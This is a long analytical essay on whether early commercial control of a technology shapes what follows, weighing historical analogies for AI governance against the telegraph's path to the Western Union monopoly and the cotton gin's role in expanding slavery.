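# Historical analogies for AI and whether early commercial control of a technology shapes what follows

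## What the analogies are and what early commercial capture means

Historical analogies for artificial intelligence (AI) are arguments about AI based on how people controlled a past technology or failed to. Writers and officials have drawn such analogies with the telegraph, the cotton gin, electricity, the railways and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Many of these arguments depend on the claim that whoever controls a technology in its first years, often a few private firms, makes decisions that later governments will struggle to change.

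*Who should hold the keys?* (Berger, 2026), a newsletter essay from November 2026, is a typical example. It recounts a dispute between Berger and Marshall Herskovitz that began with a run of outages in email, flights and banking. Herskovitz complained that AI companies had released their tools without any protection for the public. Berger answered that it was too late, and that people cannot write rules for something more intelligent than they are. Herskovitz then cited the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, in which Congress gave a civilian commission a monopoly over atomic research. He said that private companies did much of the building then too, but under federal control, and that the United States still led the world.

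The American atomic programme is the source case here, meaning the past episode used to draw a lesson about the present. Herskovitz matches the atomic contractors to the AI companies, and the commission to some federal authority over AI. He also matches the relation between them, in which private firms build and a public body controls. He concludes that if public control did not make the country lose its lead in atomic energy, it need not do so in AI.

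### Likeness on the surface and likeness in structure

Psychologists have a precise account of that last step. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, describes each side of a comparison as a set of objects and statements about them. A statement about a single object is an attribute: the sun is yellow. A statement that links two or more objects is a relation: the planet revolves around the sun. Some relations link whole statements to each other, as when the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve. Someone who hears that the atom is like the solar system pairs the objects off, sun with nucleus and planet with electron, throws away the attributes and keeps the relations. In symbols, with b for an object in the source case (Gentner's word is "base") and t for its partner in the target:

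- attribute: A(b₁) ↛ A(t₁)
- relation: R(b₁, b₂) → R(t₁, t₂)
- system of relations: R′[R₁(b₁, b₂), R₂(b₁, b₂)] → R′[R₁(t₁, t₂), R₂(t₁, t₂)]

The analogy between the solar system and the atom leaves out attributes of the sun, such as its yellow color, and some relations too. The sun is both hotter and heavier than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner's explanation is that mass belongs to a connected system with distance, attraction and revolution. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would circle the planet. Temperature isn't part of that system. Gentner called the preference for connected relations the systematicity principle. A "mere appearance" match, such as a sunflower looking like the sun, has shared attributes but no shared relations, and it explains very little.

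This gives a test for historical arguments about AI. Secret laboratories, celebrated scientists and vast budgets prove nothing about policy, though they may make an AI company look like Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Herskovitz's argument depends on the causal claim that federal control helped the American lead in atomic energy, or at least did not harm it, and that the same mechanism would work on companies that sell software to the public. It also depends on where the history ends. Berger adds that Eisenhower signed a rewrite of the law in 1954 that opened the field to private industry. A reader who starts there can draw a quite different conclusion about AI.

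Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, explains that analogy is inductive, so even a good structural match can lead to a false inference. She lists three checks: the matches must be consistent with one another, the inference must not contradict known facts about the target, and where someone is pursuing a goal, the inference should bear on that goal. People are also poor at finding the right source case. In an experiment that Gentner reports, Trench and Minervino gave participants situations that shared a structure with popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them for a persuasive analogy. The film was used by 70% of participants when the situation also closely resembled it on the surface, but by only 30% when it did not. Because the task was persuasion, the experiment is closer to policy debate than earlier memory tests were, and it gives some reason to suspect that vividness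 influences which cases people cite for AI. But surface and structure often go together in ordinary life, and experts are better than novices at recalling cases that match only in structure.

### The range of comparisons

*AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI and sorts them by what they emphasise: what AI is (a brain, an alien, a trick), how it works (an agent, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave, a legal person), what it is for (a weapon, a substitute for labour, the new electricity) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a source of catastrophe). Only a handful compare AI to something from history, such as a past technology. The choice among these matters because each draws policymakers' attention to different problems. Nuclear weapons lead them to think about proliferation and races between states, while electricity leads them to think about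 industrial change and inequality.

Court cases also involve disputes over analogies. In copyright suits against the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, as Maas recounts, the plaintiffs called the models collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Critics of that description instead compared the models to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which would imply that training a model doesn't infringe copyright. But framing has a limited effect. In a 2011 study that Maas cites, participants who read about crime as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures than those who read about it as a "beast", but most people in both groups still favored law-and-order measures.

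Maas holds that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems fair when AI is compared to a brain or an alien. A historical analogy is more open to challenge, because it relies on claims about what happened and why, which historians can show to be false. Maas still sees a danger in fixing the wrong terms in law. For example, American export controls of the 1990s set thresholds for "high-performance computers" as if the technology would not change.

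Research on AI metaphors has multiplied since that review, according to the blog Making Science Public (2025). The public also has its own metaphors for AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected them from over 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024.

Writers can use the same period of history for opposite purposes. Zuckerman, in *AI’s railroad to corruption*, warns that concentrating power in the companies with the largest data centres could revive the tainted democracy of the Gilded Age, the decades of railway fortunes in the late nineteenth-century United States. Lehrer and de Quesada Covey (2026), in *AI Needs a Grange*, propose a remedy from that era, using the farmers' movement known as the Grange as a model for giving local communities a say over AI. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, combines several analogies: nuclear technology for irreversible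 risk, the Industrial Revolution for the reorganisation of work, and fifty years of computing for a pattern in which use spreads widely while production stays concentrated. Makrehchi concludes that new norms and institutions eventually made past disruptions governable, which leaves open how long that took and who was harmed in the meantime.

The comparison of AI to nuclear weapons has become more prominent than any other. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) finds it throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI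 far beyond human ability, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* likens those terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

### What scholars take from the nuclear case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews scholarly work that compares AI with nuclear technology. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, the preprint server arXiv and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that paired AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then followed up reference lists. The review includes works that are mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. It excludes works that discuss the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case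 or theory, make no explicit recommendation for AI, or argue for extending existing agreements to cover particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

Forty-three works remained after selection. The selection could easily have excluded a scholar who studied the nuclear record and found no advice in it for AI, so the review is better evidence of what people use the comparison for than of how often it succeeds.

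Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. The works on **early development** cover the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at international control, and they disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leo Szilard had limited or ambiguous success in keeping fission research quiet. The philosopher Toby Ord was more pessimistic. He concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that key ideas would leak even from an AI project with the same security, so developers who postponed safety research until the last moment would have little time for it. Zaidi and Dafoe found that for a short time after the war, governments seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body.

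Scholars writing on **international security** mostly decline to call AI as a whole an arms race, because it is a general-purpose technology, used across most of the economy like electricity, but they still borrow from strategic theory. Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of arms races with that of patent races and found that spending on safety can raise total risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power's ability to attack its rival's AI infrastructure deters that rival from seeking dominance.

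The works on **international institutions** often discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, but most stress the limits of copying it. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, companies play a far larger part, and no event has produced agreement on the danger as Hiroshima did. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful about verification, provided inspectors concentrate on computer chips. Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but concede that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive. They add that nuclear technology has no parallel to the release of a trained model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. The remaining area, **domestic safety regulation**, draws more on nuclear power than on nuclear weapons. Papers in this area recommend that developers prove in advance that risks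 stay below a set threshold, and they draw on nuclear rules for liability and incident reporting. Hatz finds this newest group the most optimistic about transferring existing methods.

Hatz concludes that critics who reject the analogy because the technologies differ overlook much of its usefulness. Scholars take concepts from it, such as deterrence, that help them say exactly how AI rivalry differs. They also take warnings, including from approaches that worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI. And they take a wider range of options, since statesmen once considered proposals for international control, which makes similar proposals for AI open to discussion. This defence is sound for those three uses, but it does not cover predictions. Herskovitz's inference that controlled companies would keep their lead holds only if the same causes operate in both cases, so differences between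 them are a serious objection. Scholars in the review admit this difficulty. Ord notes that history does not directly show what would otherwise have happened, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that the nuclear age is a sample of one.

States controlled nuclear technology early on, whereas private industry dominates AI. This is one of the differences that recur in the 43 works, and it bears directly on Herskovitz's inference.

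### Ownership, profits and rules

Commercial capture means private firms gaining control of a technology's ownership, profits or rules while these are still unsettled. A firm can control one of these without the others. For example, it may own a machine but earn little from it, or shape the regulations without owning anything. The main source cases illustrate different forms of control.

| Source case | Part at issue | What happened |
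|---|---|---|
| Telegraph (United States) | Ownership | Private companies came to own the network |
| Cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed | Profits | The inventor, Eli Whitney, failed to capture most of the gains |
| Leaded petrol | Rules | Manufacturers influenced the regulation of a poisonous additive |
| Manhattan Project | Ownership | The state owned the enterprise and private contractors did much of the work |

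Each form of capture calls for a different remedy. Public ownership changes who holds the assets, a tax changes who keeps the income, and independent research can reduce an industry's control over the evidence used to make the rules. Showing that a few companies own the leading AI models does not establish that they will keep the profits or write the law. A government that owns a technology may also take its gains and write its own rules, and the public can then find it as hard to dislodge as a private monopoly.

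### The vocabulary of early choices

Arguments about whether capture lasts rely on a few terms from economics and political science. Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, not only on present costs and preferences. For example, the first people to cross a new lawn wear a track, and later walkers follow it. If the builders had opened a different gate first, the track would be elsewhere. A path-dependent outcome can still be a good one. Makrehchi uses "path-dependent" more loosely, for progress that keeps pace with data, algorithms and computing power.

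Lock-in is the stronger claim that an early choice persists because switching isn't worthwhile for any one party, even if an alternative would serve better. For example, a parents' group may stay on a messaging service that most of its members dislike, because anyone who leaves alone loses the group. Many cases of lock-in arise from increasing returns, where each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter. A common source of increasing returns is a network effect, where a product such as the messaging service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A natural monopoly can keep a supplier in place simply because one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several, as with the water pipes under a street.

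A critical juncture is a short period in which several outcomes are possible and the choice made has lasting effects. For example, students sit anywhere on the first morning of a course, but by the second week each has a usual seat and keeps it until the summer.

A counterfactual is what would have happened if a choice had gone the other way. A traveller who oversleeps may blame the alarm clock for a missed train, but if the railway had cancelled the train, waking on time would have made no difference. The claim that early private control caused a later harm depends on a counterfactual, which nobody can observe. Comparisons between countries can partly substitute for it. Broadband Breakfast's *Lesson 3* (2026) contrasts the United States, where a private company held the telephone monopoly, with most other countries, where the state's postal service ran the telephones. But countries differ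 in many other ways, so a difference in outcomes may not be due to who owned the telephones.

People who argue from the telegraph, cotton, the bomb and leaded petrol divide on four questions:

1. Do technologies get stuck on an early path, or do people leave it when something better appears?
2. Do the laws and rules of a technology's early years last, or do later governments rewrite them?
3. Does public or private ownership change the outcome, once one allows for the institutions already in place?
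4. How much of AI's ownership and rules have firms and governments already settled?

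## The view that early private ownership sets the course: the telegraph

People often cite the American telegraph to argue that a government settles a technology's future when it declines to own it. In *Congress needs to support the marketplace of ideas*, law professor Kevin Frazier dates the mistake to 4 March 1847. He writes that Congress looked that day at a recent year's accounts for the telegraph line between Washington and Baltimore, which Samuel Morse had built with federal money. Upkeep had cost $3,925.14, while message fees had brought in $413.44. The postmaster general sold the line. By 1866 a private company, Western Union, had squeezed out its competitors.

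Frazier objects to the sale on constitutional grounds. The Constitution lets Congress establish post offices and post roads, and in 1790 the post was the only network for distributing information. The Post Office Act of 1792 subsidised the delivery of newspapers and let publishers exchange copies for free. The number of post offices grew from 69 in 1788 to more than 13,000 in 1840. Frazier concludes that Congress has a duty to maintain a "marketplace of ideas" on whatever network carries most information, and that it abandoned this duty in 1847. Control then passed to corporations, which he finds "far scarier" than government because they must seek profit and voters cannot remove them. He thinks democracy is worth the expense, and he wants Americans to ask who should operate that marketplace in the age of AI.

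The postal clause grants a power, so Frazier needs a further argument to show that it also imposes a duty. But the idea behind his argument was around at the time. In March 1845, when the House Committee of Ways and Means considered extending Morse's line to New York, it began with the same clause, which it read as making the government a common carrier of letters and newspapers.

Paul Starr's history of American communications, *The Creation of the Media* (2004), argues that political decisions made while a medium is new constrain later ones, which makes the government's refusal to own the telegraph network important. Another such history, Tim Wu's *The Master Switch* (2010), describes a cycle in which information industries begin in open competition and end under the control of one company or cartel. That cycle could happen in any industry that starts out private, whether or not a government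 once had the chance to buy it.

### Morse's offer to the government

In February 1837 the Treasury secretary asked for advice on a national "system of telegraphs". The historian Richard R. John recounts in *The Selling of Samuel Morse* (Invention & Technology, 2010) that 17 of the 18 people who replied had in mind an optical telegraph, in which human operators passed signals by sight. France already had such a network, with mechanical arms on towers. Morse, a painter turned professor, was the only one who proposed using electricity.

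In his design, the sender set a row of metal type with teeth along one edge and cranked it under a lever. Each tooth tipped the lever, which dipped a forked wire into two cups of mercury and closed a circuit. At the far end, an electromagnet pulled a second lever, and a pencil attached to it marked a moving strip of paper. The marks stood for numbers, which the receiver turned into words using a dictionary.

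Sources disagree about when Morse patented the telegraph. Tomas Nonnenmacher's economic history of the industry gives 1838. But the patent itself, *Improvement in the Mode of Communicating Information by Signals*, is dated 20 June 1840, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *O'Reilly et al. v. Morse et al* also gives 1840. The earlier date is probably that of the application, which Morse filed in 1838.

The patent was worth offering to Congress because the law had recently changed. Until 1836, as John explains, anyone who paid a fee could have a patent, and the courts settled conflicts later. The Patent Office Act of that year made officials examine each claim first, which turned patents into assets that investors could trade with some confidence. The Patent Office therefore helped create the private property that Morse held in the telegraph. Its head, Henry Ellsworth, had been at Yale with Morse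 and promoted his telegraph in official reports.

Morse distrusted both private and government monopolies over the telegraph. In a letter of 15 February 1838 to Francis O. J. Smith, a congressman from Maine, he wrote that a "company of speculators" with a monopoly might enrich itself while bankrupting thousands, and that government alone might do "vast mischief to the republic". He proposed dividing control between them. The government would hold the sole right to the telegraph and run its own line for official messages. It would also sell licences to any person or company that wanted to connect two points, under rules it set, and the private lines would compete with one another. Morse promised to offer his rights to the government first.

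In April 1838 the House Committee on Commerce, which Smith chaired, reported that "the Government alone should possess the right to control and regulate" the invention, and it proposed $30,000 for a trial over fifty miles. Smith was secretly Morse's partner while Morse sought federal money, according to *Samuel F. B. Morse*, a government history page. Some of the men who argued against private ownership therefore stood to gain if Congress bought them out. This is a reason to discount their enthusiasm, but it does not refute their prediction.

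Congress ran out of time in 1838, and the Committee on Commerce returned to the subject in December 1842. Its argument about early choices was more precise than Frazier's. The committee warned that a private monopoly might seriously injure the Post Office, and that by then the government could stop it only by interfering with the rights of the inventor and the shareholders more than justice or public opinion would support. This is close to the modern idea of lock-in, because private owners acquire legitimate claims that make it harder to change course.

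Congress granted the $30,000 in 1843, and Morse completed a 40-mile line in May 1844. Smith saw that both parties were about to hold their presidential conventions in Baltimore, and crowds gathered at Morse's Washington office for news from the conventions. In 1845 the Post Office Department took over the line and charged the public for messages. John calls it the world's first electrical medium to operate on those terms.

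Ellsworth, several influential newspapers and Henry Clay, the Whig candidate for president in 1844, then favoured a federal buyout. In June 1844 and again in February 1845, Morse and Smith asked Congress to pay for an extension to New York, and failed both times. The Post Office did not yet have a full year of accounts, so the losses that Frazier quotes cannot explain these refusals, though they may have influenced the sale. Frazier cites a 1913 postal commission, which wrote that the postmaster general gave up the line because postal finances were poor and he had lost hope of support from Congress.

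The accounts are also weak evidence about what a national public telegraph would have earned. According to John, nobody expected the trial line to cover its costs, because the two cities were close together and already had excellent mail. In December 1844 Morse told the Treasury that telegraph receipts could reach $600,000 a year, but he was trying to sell a patent and his figure was untested.

### From seventy-five companies to one

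At first, private investors, like Congress, did not want the national network. Nonnenmacher reports that Morse tried to sell his patent to several groups of businessmen and none would buy it. His business manager, Amos Kendall, a former postmaster general, then failed to find backers for a single national system. John points out that venture capital was scarce in the United States, whereas British investors paid £115,000 in 1845 for a major stake in a rival telegraph. Kendall had to sell the rights piecemeal to regional groups. Smith quarrelled with him and took New England, New York and the upper Midwest as his own territory.

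Entering the telegraph business was cheap. A bill before Congress in late 1844 put the cost of new line at $461 a mile, so a company could connect two cities for tens of thousands of dollars. Competitors could also use other machines, including Royal House's printing telegraph of 1846 and Alexander Bain's chemical telegraph of 1849. In 1851 the census counted 75 companies with 21,147 miles of wire. Ten of them ran lines into New York City, and four competed between New York and Buffalo, where new entrants pushed rates down by more than half.

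Fifteen years later, one firm owned almost all of this. Part of the reason was the network effect. A telegraph network with n offices can connect n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Two separate networks with 50 offices each can connect 1,225 pairs apiece, or 2,450 in total, but if they join they can connect 4,950. Companies that competed for traffic between two cities therefore looked for allies beyond those cities. But an alliance adds as many pairs as a merger, so the network effect explains why companies cooperated but not, by itself, why they merged.

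Garbled messages are a large part of that explanation. A telegram from Boston to St. Louis could cross the lines of five firms, and when it arrived damaged or not at all, no firm took responsibility. Most customers were businesses, for which a wrong price was often worse than no message. If each of the five firms spoiled 2% of messages, nearly 10% would arrive damaged. If one firm then paid for better wire and halved its own errors, the total would fall only to about 9%. Customers would hardly notice, and the other four firms would share the benefit without paying for it. A company that owned the whole route would bear the whole loss, so it would have reason to take care. Nonnenmacher counts this as a real gain in efficiency from mergers between connecting lines.

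The piecemeal sales of patent rights had split the country into territories and held back a national company, but a patent also let its owner shut rivals down. According to Nonnenmacher, a court ruled in 1852 that Bain's telegraph infringed Morse's patent, after which Bain lines across the country merged with Morse lines. The surviving regional companies then acquired rights to House's machine as well, and in 1859, by John's account, the industry pooled its leading patents. A newcomer now had to match a large network without the best-known designs. The Supreme Court did limit this power by rejecting Morse's claim to every use of electromagnetism for sending messages at a distance, though it upheld him as the first inventor.

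Companies on the same route also had reason to merge because they could share one line of poles and one office, and stop undercutting each other. Between 1853 and 1857 the six largest regional firms signed a pooling agreement known as the Treaty of Six Nations. By 1864 only two of the six remained, Western Union and the American Telegraph Company, along with a newer rival, the United States Telegraph Company. Western Union absorbed the other two by 1866.

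### Prices, profits and politics under Western Union

Nonnenmacher calls Western Union the first nationwide industrial monopoly, with over 90% of the market. Its record supports both its critics and its defenders. Between 1867 and 1900, the average charge for a message fell from $1.09 to 30 cents, while the number of messages a year rose from 5.8 million to 63.2 million. Over the same period, the company kept 30 to 40% of its revenue as net profit.

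Prices in general also fell in these decades, so customers saved less in real terms than in nominal terms. Judging by its profits, the company could have charged less and stayed in business. But one set of poles between New York and Buffalo cost less to maintain than the earlier four, and it's hard to know how much of that saving customers would have received under competition. Frazier's complaint that the monopoly limited the telegraph to an elite is too strong, since the business grew elevenfold, but it has some merit. The United States had about 76 million people in 1900, and Western Union carried less than one telegram per person a year.

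Western Union's alliance with the Associated Press, a news service owned by its member newspapers, is better evidence of harm. *Three monopolies that built the telegraph* (Kovarik, 2023) describes two monopolies tied by an exclusive contract, with shared offices in New York. Western Union gave the Associated Press far lower rates than any competing news service could get, and in return the Associated Press protected Western Union from criticism in the press. Members could also keep new papers out of the service, and a new paper had little chance without telegraphed news. When a socialist magazine accused the agency of bias against striking miners, there was a plausible mechanism for such bias, since the agency took reports only from member papers and coal companies owned the ones in West Virginia.

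Reformers tried repeatedly to change this. Congress considered 96 bills and resolutions on the two monopolies between 1870 and 1910, by Kovarik's count, and committees wrote 48 reports. The most common proposal was to put the telegraph under the Post Office, as Britain had done. Nonnenmacher finds that Western Union's lobby blocked almost everything. The few measures that passed either helped the company or went unenforced, and the states could do little about a business that crossed their borders. By this stage Western Union had all three parts of commercial capture: it owned the network, kept large profits from it and strongly influenced the rules.

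Some corrections came, but slowly. Two competing news services started in 1907 and 1909, and the Justice Department forced Western Union to carry their reports at equal rates. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled that the Associated Press had no special exemption from antitrust law, and it had to admit new members on equal terms. *The Atlantic* had suggested the same remedy in 1914.

### How much the sale of 1847 decided

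In 1838 Morse predicted a private monopoly, and the committee of 1842 predicted that it would be hard to undo. Both predictions came true, but it is less clear that the sale caused either outcome.

Western Union completed its final mergers nineteen years after the sale, and the market was competitive for much of that time. Congress could have bought a regional company, set conditions on mergers or required firms to carry each other's messages. A public owner would also have faced the pressures that produced one private network, since the Post Office would have wanted to reach every town, avoid duplicate lines and take responsibility for a message from end to end. The choice in the 1840s probably affected who would own the single network more than whether there would be one.

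Western Union's dominance did not last. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876 and offered to sell the patent to Western Union for $100,000, but the company declined. In the 1890s Western Union could easily have gained control of AT&T, the successor to Bell's company, but its managers preferred to pay higher dividends. In 1909 AT&T took control of Western Union by buying 30% of its stock. By 1945 AT&T's yearly revenue was $1.9 billion, ten times what the country spent on domestic telegrams.

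Kovarik goes further and argues that people invented the telephone specifically to get around the telegraph monopoly. The evidence is that Gardiner Hubbard, who led the campaign to nationalise the telegraph, paid for experiments he hoped would undermine Western Union's patents, and those experiments led to Bell's telephone. Hubbard's motive shows how a monopoly can provoke its own competition. But Bell offered to sell Western Union the patent, which does not fit a settled plan to escape the company. Its managers could have accepted and kept the telephone for themselves.

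Even then, the replacement was slow. Local calls still made up 97% of the telephone's business in 1900, and long-distance calls were expensive for decades afterwards. Nonnenmacher gives these rates between New York and Chicago:

| Year | Telegram | Three-minute telephone call |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | $1.55 | – |
| 1870 | $1.00 | – |
| 1890 | $0.40 | – |
| 1902 | – | $5.45 |
| 1919 | $0.60 | $4.65 |
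| 1950 | $0.75 | $1.50 |
| 1960 | $1.45 | $1.45 |
| 1970 | $2.25 | $1.05 |

(The telegram rate is for ten words until 1950 and fifteen from 1960.) The monopoly lasted long enough to matter to the people who lived under it. Western Union's later decline did not help a customer in the 1880s who wanted to send urgent news to another city.

The claim that early choices persist is stronger for the type of owner than for a particular firm. AT&T later became a monopoly too, and under pressure from the Justice Department it gave up Western Union in 1913 and agreed to connect independent telephone companies to its lines. The telephone network stayed in private hands except for twelve months ending in August 1919, which are the subject of Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office* (2026).

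The persistence of private ownership doesn't by itself prove lock-in, however. If most members of Congress wanted a public telegraph and the company's lobbyists stopped them, then private ownership survived because it had become too hard to remove. If most members preferred private enterprise all along, they would have rejected the 96 proposals even without a lobby, and the refusals of 1844 and 1845 already reflected that preference. Nonnenmacher's account of the lobbying supports the first explanation, but Congress turned down the extension to New York before any telegraph company existed to lobby against it, which supports the second.

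Frazier's counterfactual is also weak because it compares the monopoly that happened with a public telegraph that works well. In 1847 the Post Office was short of money and Congress did not want to pay for more lines, so a realistic public network might have been small, at least at first. Public ownership did not ensure public access either. Morse told Congress in 1842 that European governments reserved their optical telegraphs for official business, at great expense and with no direct benefit to the people. His 1838 plan for a public line alongside competing, licensed private lines avoids some of these problems, but no one tried it. The private companies would still have faced pressure to merge, although the government that licensed them could have refused permission.

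### What carries over to AI

Concern about private power over AI does not depend on the telegraph analogy. Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist, writes in Free Systems' *THE CYBERNATION REVOLUTION* that the newsletter focuses on the risk that AI will concentrate economic and political power. He is also cautious about forecasts. In 1964 a group that included the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the chemist Linus Pauling warned President Johnson that automation would soon make most work unnecessary, and urged radical measures. Hall says they were badly wrong but suspects that this time could be different. Their error shows that a government that acts early may address the wrong problem.

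*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), by Adam Thierer, objects more broadly that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control or even public ownership, always with the same argument. The telegraph fits his description, but it's an awkward example for him because the monopoly that people warned about did arrive.

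The clearest similarity between the telegraph and AI is scale. After 1866 a newcomer could challenge Western Union only with a large network of its own. The one lasting rival, the Postal Telegraph Company, belonged to a man who had already made a fortune in mining. It grew by buying bankrupt lines but never held more than 10 to 20% of the market. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) describes a similar barrier in AI, where better systems require ever more computing power, data and electricity. The few organisations that can afford such systems may capture all the economic value they produce. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that AI can scale globally, and treats radical concentration of the world economy as a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome.

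Telegraph companies started out small and cheap, and entering the industry became prohibitively expensive only after they had merged. The most capable AI systems are already expensive to build. If cost is the deciding factor, AI might skip the competitive years that followed 1847, and governments would have less time to respond than Congress had.

AI may lack the interconnected wires that gave telegraph companies a strong reason to combine. A request to an AI model travels over the existing internet to a data centre, and the company that runs the model is responsible for the answer. Customers of one AI company don't need it to reach the customers of another, so the network effect is weaker than it was for telegrams. This could change if AI agents from different companies start to pass tasks along a chain. It may then be unclear which company is responsible for a mistake in the middle, as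 it was with telegrams, and customers may prefer one firm that handles everything.

The difference affects what a government could usefully do. Rules that made telegraph and telephone companies carry each other's traffic at equal rates dealt with a source of those companies' power. Such rules would do little in a market where the main barrier to entry is the price of a data centre.

A present-day version of the argument is more about the government's skill with technology than about ownership. In *From Customer to Hostage*, Mullins (2026) argues that the US government has come to depend on its vendors because it treats technology as something to buy, like pencils or office furniture. The history of the telegraph offers some support. John notes that when the Post Office briefly ran the Washington–Baltimore line, it wrote operating rules that private telegraph companies later copied into their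 bylaws. After the sale, the Post Office could no longer learn from running a line.

The offer Congress had in 1844 was also unusually simple, because one inventor held the leading patent and wanted the government to have it, and no national network existed yet. Today several companies compete to build the most capable AI models, and no single patent would give a government control over them.

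## The view that existing institutions matter more than the machine or its owner: cotton

Eli Whitney gained much less from his patent than Samuel Morse, who could offer his to Congress. Whitney patented a cotton gin in March 1794, but mechanics across the South copied it without paying him, and nobody controlled ginning the way Western Union later controlled the telegraph. The gin still has a worse reputation than the telegraph, because many people believe it rescued American slavery and spread it westward.

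Writers on AI like this story because a labour-saving machine seems to have had the opposite of its expected effect. In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) list the gin among inventions of the last thousand years that brought nothing like shared prosperity. They accept that it made cotton growing far more productive, but add that it "intensified the savagery of slavery". They argue that ordinary people gained from past technologies only after workers and voters organised to demand a share, and that people will have to do the same with AI.

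Evans-Lao makes a similar argument in *AI and the Cotton Gin*, a New Zealand student magazine essay about a planned data centre: people use a new device according to the priorities and incentives their society already has. Evans-Lao's example from AI is the poorly paid, irregular work of labelling data and screening horrific material for companies that advertise their systems as autonomous. On this view, who gains from a machine depends less on who invented or owns it than on existing institutions, above all the laws that govern work and property.

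### How saving labour can increase the demand for it

A labour-saving machine reduces the work needed for each unit of a product, but the total work also depends on how many units people buy. Suppose a pound of lint, the cleaned fibre, takes one hour of ginning and one hour of other work, such as planting and picking. If a new gin cuts the ginning to 0.02 hours, the pound takes 1.02 hours instead of 2. If the price follows the cost of labour, it falls to 51% of its old level.

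How much sales grow depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity of 1.5, sales grow by a factor of 0.51^(−1.5), or about 2.75, compared with a factor of only 1.4 when the elasticity is 0.5.

| | Before | After, elasticity 1.5 | After, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (pounds) | 1 | 2.75 | 1.40 |
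| Ginning (hours) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Other work (hours) | 1 | 2.75 | 1.40 |
| Total labour (hours) | 2 | 2.80 | 1.43 |

If a pound of cotton takes h hours of labour and the elasticity of demand is ε, total labour is proportional to h^(1−ε). Cutting h therefore raises total labour when ε is above 1 and lowers it when ε is below 1. But the work outside the gin house increases in both cases, so planters would have wanted more people in the fields even if demand for cotton had been inelastic.

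These numbers are invented, except for the fiftyfold saving in ginning, which matches Whitney's own estimate. In *How Eli Whitney Single-handedly Started the Civil War* (Commonplace, 2025), the historian Ariel Ron considers that estimate exaggerated but adds that even a tenth of it would have been significant. The example supports this, since total labour still rises to about 2.6 hours with a fivefold saving and an elasticity of 1.5. Once ginning is a small part of the work, speeding it up further changes little.

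The arithmetic measures how much work there is, but not who benefits from it. When employers compete for free workers, those workers can hold out for better pay. Enslaved people could not leave, so their owners kept the gains. Acemoglu and Johnson write that under coercion, greater demand for labour "translated not into higher wages but into harsher treatment". They quote an enslaved man who recalled that planters used the whip more whenever the English price of cotton rose, even by half a farthing a pound. Planters also developed account books to record how much they extracted from each worker and plan how to extract more.

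By Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, the number of people enslaved in the United States grew from about 908,000 in 1808, when importing slaves became illegal, to 3.2 million in 1850, of whom 1.8 million worked in cotton. Over the whole period, slaveholders and traders forced around a million people to move to the new cotton lands.

Free workers can also lose from automation, but at a different point. In Britain, machines took over spinning yarn before they took over weaving. For a time this helped handloom weavers, because cheap yarn made their part of the work more valuable. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) describes how, after the power loom arrived, the industry's output and profits boomed while weavers' wages collapsed and stayed low for decades.

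Similarly, if AI does half of a job cheaply and customers respond by buying much more, the people who do the other half may be in greater demand. But that protection ends when AI can do the other half too. A machine that also planted and picked the cotton would leave no work for anyone, however much sales grew.

### What historians have corrected

In *Toward a Political Economy of Slave Labor*, Edward Baptist (2019) complains that people usually tell the history of cotton slavery as if it depended on a single machine. Students learn that cleaning cotton was a bottleneck and that Whitney's cotton gin removed it. Historians have found several problems with this story.

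Whitney did not invent the cotton gin, which people in India and China had used for many centuries before him. In these earlier gins, two rollers drew the fibre through a gap too narrow for the seeds. English colonists used them in Virginia, and their successors added treadles, flywheels and animal power. In 1788 Joseph Eve designed a roller gin that fed itself, though it was expensive and unreliable. Whitney compared his invention to existing gins when he boasted that one man and a horse could outdo "fifty men with the old machines". Evans-Lao gives the usual figure of one pound of cotton a day before the gin, but that is the rate for cleaning by hand. Whitney reckoned that a worker at a foot-powered gin cleaned about 25 pounds a day.

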